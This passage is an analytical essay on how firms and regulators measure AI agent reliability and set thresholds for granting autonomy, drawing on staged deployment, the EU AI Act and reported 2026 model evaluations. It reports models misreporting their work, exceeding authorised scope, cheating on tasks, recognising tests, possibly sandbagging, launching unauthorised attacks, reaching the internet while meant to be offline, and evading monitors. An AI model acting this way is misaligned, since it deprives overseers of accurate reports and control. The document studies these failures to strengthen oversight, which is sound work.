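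Fewer interruptions should help people take the remaining ones seriously, but the number of interruptions again measures only how much supervision takes place. Cursor's engineers tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from normal work. They also invented cases in which an agent read passwords or altered customers' data, because such events were too rare in ordinary use. These cases serve the same purpose as planted errors, but Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of them the reviewer stopped. A reviewer that blocks 4% of actions could be catching nearly all the dangerous ones or very few.

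## What happens when an indicator decides how much autonomy a system gets?

After a firm has measured its agent's reliability, it still has to decide what to let the agent do. It could consider all the figures together, or it could write a rule beforehand, for example that the agent may pay refunds without approval once it makes no more than 40 errors in 400 rechecked decisions. Such a rule is harder to relax when the firm is in a hurry, but it also gives the agent's vendor a reason to lower that one number by any available means.

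### Pass marks and stages

Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues sent Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to a US government standards body. The response recommends minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from isolated testing to real work. Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety would each have a minimum, so that a good average could not hide one bad result. The minimums would also depend on the job, with a chatbot that handles money needing higher scores for consistency and safety than a research assistant used inside a company.

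The refund firm could grant authority in three stages. At first the agent decides every request, but only the clerk's decisions take effect. Then the agent's decisions take effect if the clerk approves them. Finally the agent pays some claims alone.

Whether an agent meets a pass mark between these stages depends partly on chance. At 40 dollars an error, the agent is worth using if it gets fewer than 12.5% of requests wrong. An agent at that rate has only about a 7% chance of passing, which requires 40 errors or fewer in 400 decisions, so agents that aren't worth using rarely pass. But the firm's present agent, which gets 10% wrong, would fail almost half the time. If the firm relaxed the mark to 50 errors, its agent would nearly always pass, but so would about half of the agents at the break-even rate. The firm would need a larger sample to reduce both kinds of mistake.

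OpenAI widens access to a much more powerful system in stages. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model acts as people intend) that could block Astra models from internal use. The models then went through a period of restricted use before employees could widely use them as coding agents. Outside the company, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first.

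Some thresholds work the other way round, so that a high score brings restrictions. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model is Critical under OpenAI's rules if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Reaching the threshold doesn't rule out release, so the protection it provides depends on how well those safeguards work. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. It has since released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that is also Critical.

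A permission should also specify the settings it covers. On OpenAI's test of prompts that tend to cause errors, GPT-6.1 Terra got 4.3% wrong at maximum reasoning effort and 16.7% at low effort. A firm that approved the model based on the 4.3% figure and then switched to low effort to save money would get nearly four times as many errors.

Some triggers for withdrawing autonomy act faster than others. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which calls for designers to define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them and have it fall back to safe behaviour. The refund firm would do this if its software sent every request about a new product straight to the clerk. A rise in the agent's error rate is a slower trigger because it takes weeks to show up in a sample. A single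 payment outside the agent's permissions could suspend it at once, whatever its average error rate.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and by what measure. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article mentions automation bias but doesn't specify what share of the system's errors they must catch.

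Neither article sets a minimum accuracy. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, but the Act largely leaves developers to choose them. Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each caught 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same errors.

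These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Older engineering standards do set numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, with a lower permitted chance of failure where the consequences are worse. For a safety function that acts only occasionally, the limit is fewer than one failure in 10 demands at the lowest level and fewer than one in 10,000 at the highest. The refund agent, which fails one time in ten, would just miss the lowest level. In March 2026, the Princeton researchers were still asking the US standards body to write comparable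 guidance for AI agents, because the field had no agreed way to measure their reliability beyond accuracy.

Aviation regulators require evidence that an aircraft system meets a reliability target before it enters service, and the target is stricter when a failure would be worse. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets. Under the AI Act, the developer of a hiring system can argue that a much lower standard is appropriate for the system's purpose.

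*Measuring Reliability*, a training card produced with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, suggests that AI replacing people or established methods must be at least as reliable as they were. This sets a floor without requiring the same reliability figure for every system. The card is meant to prompt discussion in defence projects and isn't binding, but the floor is easy to apply. The refund agent falls below it overall but just meets it on simple returns, where it matches the clerk. Selective handoff meets it comfortably. Under this floor, the firm couldn't let the agent decide everything, although that is cheaper than using the clerk. Such a strict floor makes sense where errors kill people, but it seems too strict for refunds.

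### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

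The same model had improved at persisting when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. This is plausible because an agent that keeps going after an obstacle has more opportunities to overstep. A release rule based only on completed tasks would probably have favoured the model, so the case supports having separate minimums.

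It is less informative about numerical rules, because neither Rai nor Mint reports a score or a pass mark. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

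GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short on two things, one of which was reporting honestly to users. Its successor is worse at telling users about obstacles than the model OpenAI was already selling. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the shelved model may have been much worse, and omitting an obstacle is only one way to mislead a user. Outsiders could have checked whether the standard changed if OpenAI had published a pass mark.

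### How a test loses its value

Goodhart's law can weaken a pass mark even if nobody cheats. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions of a refund agent, all of which get 12.5% of requests wrong. Each has a 7% chance of passing the test that allows 40 errors in 400 requests, so the chance that at least one passes is slightly better than even. If the firm retested every successful version on fresh requests, it would reject nearly all of those that had passed by luck.

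Training on the test itself distorts the result more. A supplier that obtained the 400 requests and their answers could train an agent to get all of them right, and the agent's score would then be almost useless for predicting how well it would handle the next 400.

The choice of test cases can also make a new system look better than it is. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and it warns in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that those models' lower scores are therefore to be expected. Even an unchanged system can appear to improve on such a test. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting any request right on each attempt, it will get about 90 right when rerun on 100 requests it previously got wrong.

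Errors in a benchmark are worse when its score determines how much autonomy a system gets. In the airline test that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of the original 50 tasks had errors. If every faulty task marked correct work as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52%. If the required score were 90%, only an agent that had learned the wrong answers could pass, so a supplier would have a reason to train its agent to give those answers.

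Sometimes there is no agreed score. METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, after the model had cheated on some of the tasks. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considers none of these estimates robust. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates amounts to more than two and a half years of progress. A rule that required extra safeguards above 40 hours would apply under the two higher estimates but not the lowest.

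A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the results thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. These signs don't prove that the model changed its behaviour, but they make a good test result weaker evidence that it will behave well at work. With a threshold such as Critical, a system might score below its ability because a weak result brings fewer restrictions. thezvi suspects that this happened in some of the model's biology tests, but bases this on an uneven pattern of scores.

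Even an honestly measured score goes out of date. The Princeton researchers recommend retesting agents regularly because suppliers update them often and newer versions aren't always more reliable. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found that it had become worse in some respects at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to extract help that a model should refuse) and adjusted it. A firm can tie each permission to a specific version and return every new version to an earlier stage until it passes.

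### Remedies and the evidence for them

The obvious way to prevent training on a test is to keep it hidden. In its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker whose output it had not used in training. If a model resists the familiar attacks much better than the unfamiliar ones, it has learned to handle those particular attacks more than to resist jailbreaks in general. OpenAI reports high refusal rates and takes them as a sign that the training works. But the company wrote both halves of the test, and real attackers may try something that neither half contains.

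Tests also have to change, because once most systems pass a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. For this reason, OpenAI has dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. Changing tests makes scores from different years hard to compare, as OpenAI warns. Running the old system on the new test solves much of this problem, and OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra after revising its alignment evaluations.

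Outside evaluators can reach a different answer from the developer. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was run on a smaller set of tests.

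Both results could be right. Ordinary coding gives a model fewer chances to misbehave than a cybersecurity exercise does, and AISI tested the models without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model would complete more of them even if it was no more likely to try. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the models' behaviour. Still, a firm that read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the newer model was safer on this point. This comparison shows why a developer shouldn't be the only one choosing the tests, though it can't show how often outside evaluators change a decision.

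Incident reports cover failures that nobody thought to test for. The Princeton researchers credit aviation's anonymous reporting system with enormous safety gains, though they give no figures, and want something similar for AI agents, with each report recording which kind of reliability failed. There is some evidence from AI that reports lead to changes. OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and evaluation after more than 1,000 of its agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It also checked the safeguards on its public products against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it.

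Incident reports can easily become unreliable if their number affects how much authority an agent gets. If the refund firm took authority away from any agent with five reported incidents, the team running the agent would have a reason not to report the fifth. It helps to make reports anonymous, leave their number out of the decision, and use their contents to write better tests.

Monitoring a system in use avoids the difference between test and work, because there is no separate test for the system to recognise. For example, an outsider draws the random sample of refund decisions after the agent has made them, so neither the agent nor its supplier can prepare for the chosen cases.

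Continuous monitoring can find serious failures sooner, but somebody has to act on the alarm. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If refund requests arrived evenly over an eight-hour day, the firm's agent would decide about 310 of them in two and a half hours. An automatic stop would be faster, but false alarms would sometimes stop the agent too.

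OpenAI says its monitors are less dependable with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, based mostly on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. Six days after publishing the system card, the company added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Imperfect thresholds or judgement?

A written threshold can go wrong in many ways, but it is usually a better indicator than the impression of an experienced manager deciding without one. People revise their opinion of an AI more slowly than the evidence warrants, and they rarely learn of failures that went unnoticed at the time. A commercial deadline can also sway them. If a written threshold is wrong, people can at least see the error and correct it.

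A test can also remain useful despite considerable gaming. Suppose half the refund agents on the market get 8% of requests wrong and the other half get 15% wrong. If nobody games a test that allows up to 40 errors in 400 requests, about 94% of the better agents pass and almost none of the worse ones do. Suppose the suppliers of the worse agents then learn to make them appear to get only 10% wrong. Slightly more than half of those agents now pass, but a firm that picks an agent that passed still has about a 63% chance of getting a better one, compared with 50% if it picks without a test. The test becomes useless only when bad agents pass as often as good ones. It becomes harmful if they pass more often, as they might if the firm judged agents by customer complaints.

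The more serious objection is that people may treat a pass as proof and stop checking the agent. A weak test could then leave them worse off than if they had admitted that nobody knows whether the agent is reliable. The firm can reduce this risk by letting each pass expire after a few months. It can also let managers hold back an agent that passed, but not release one that failed. Some useful agents would then wait longer than necessary, but that is a small drawback if the wrong decision is hard to undo.
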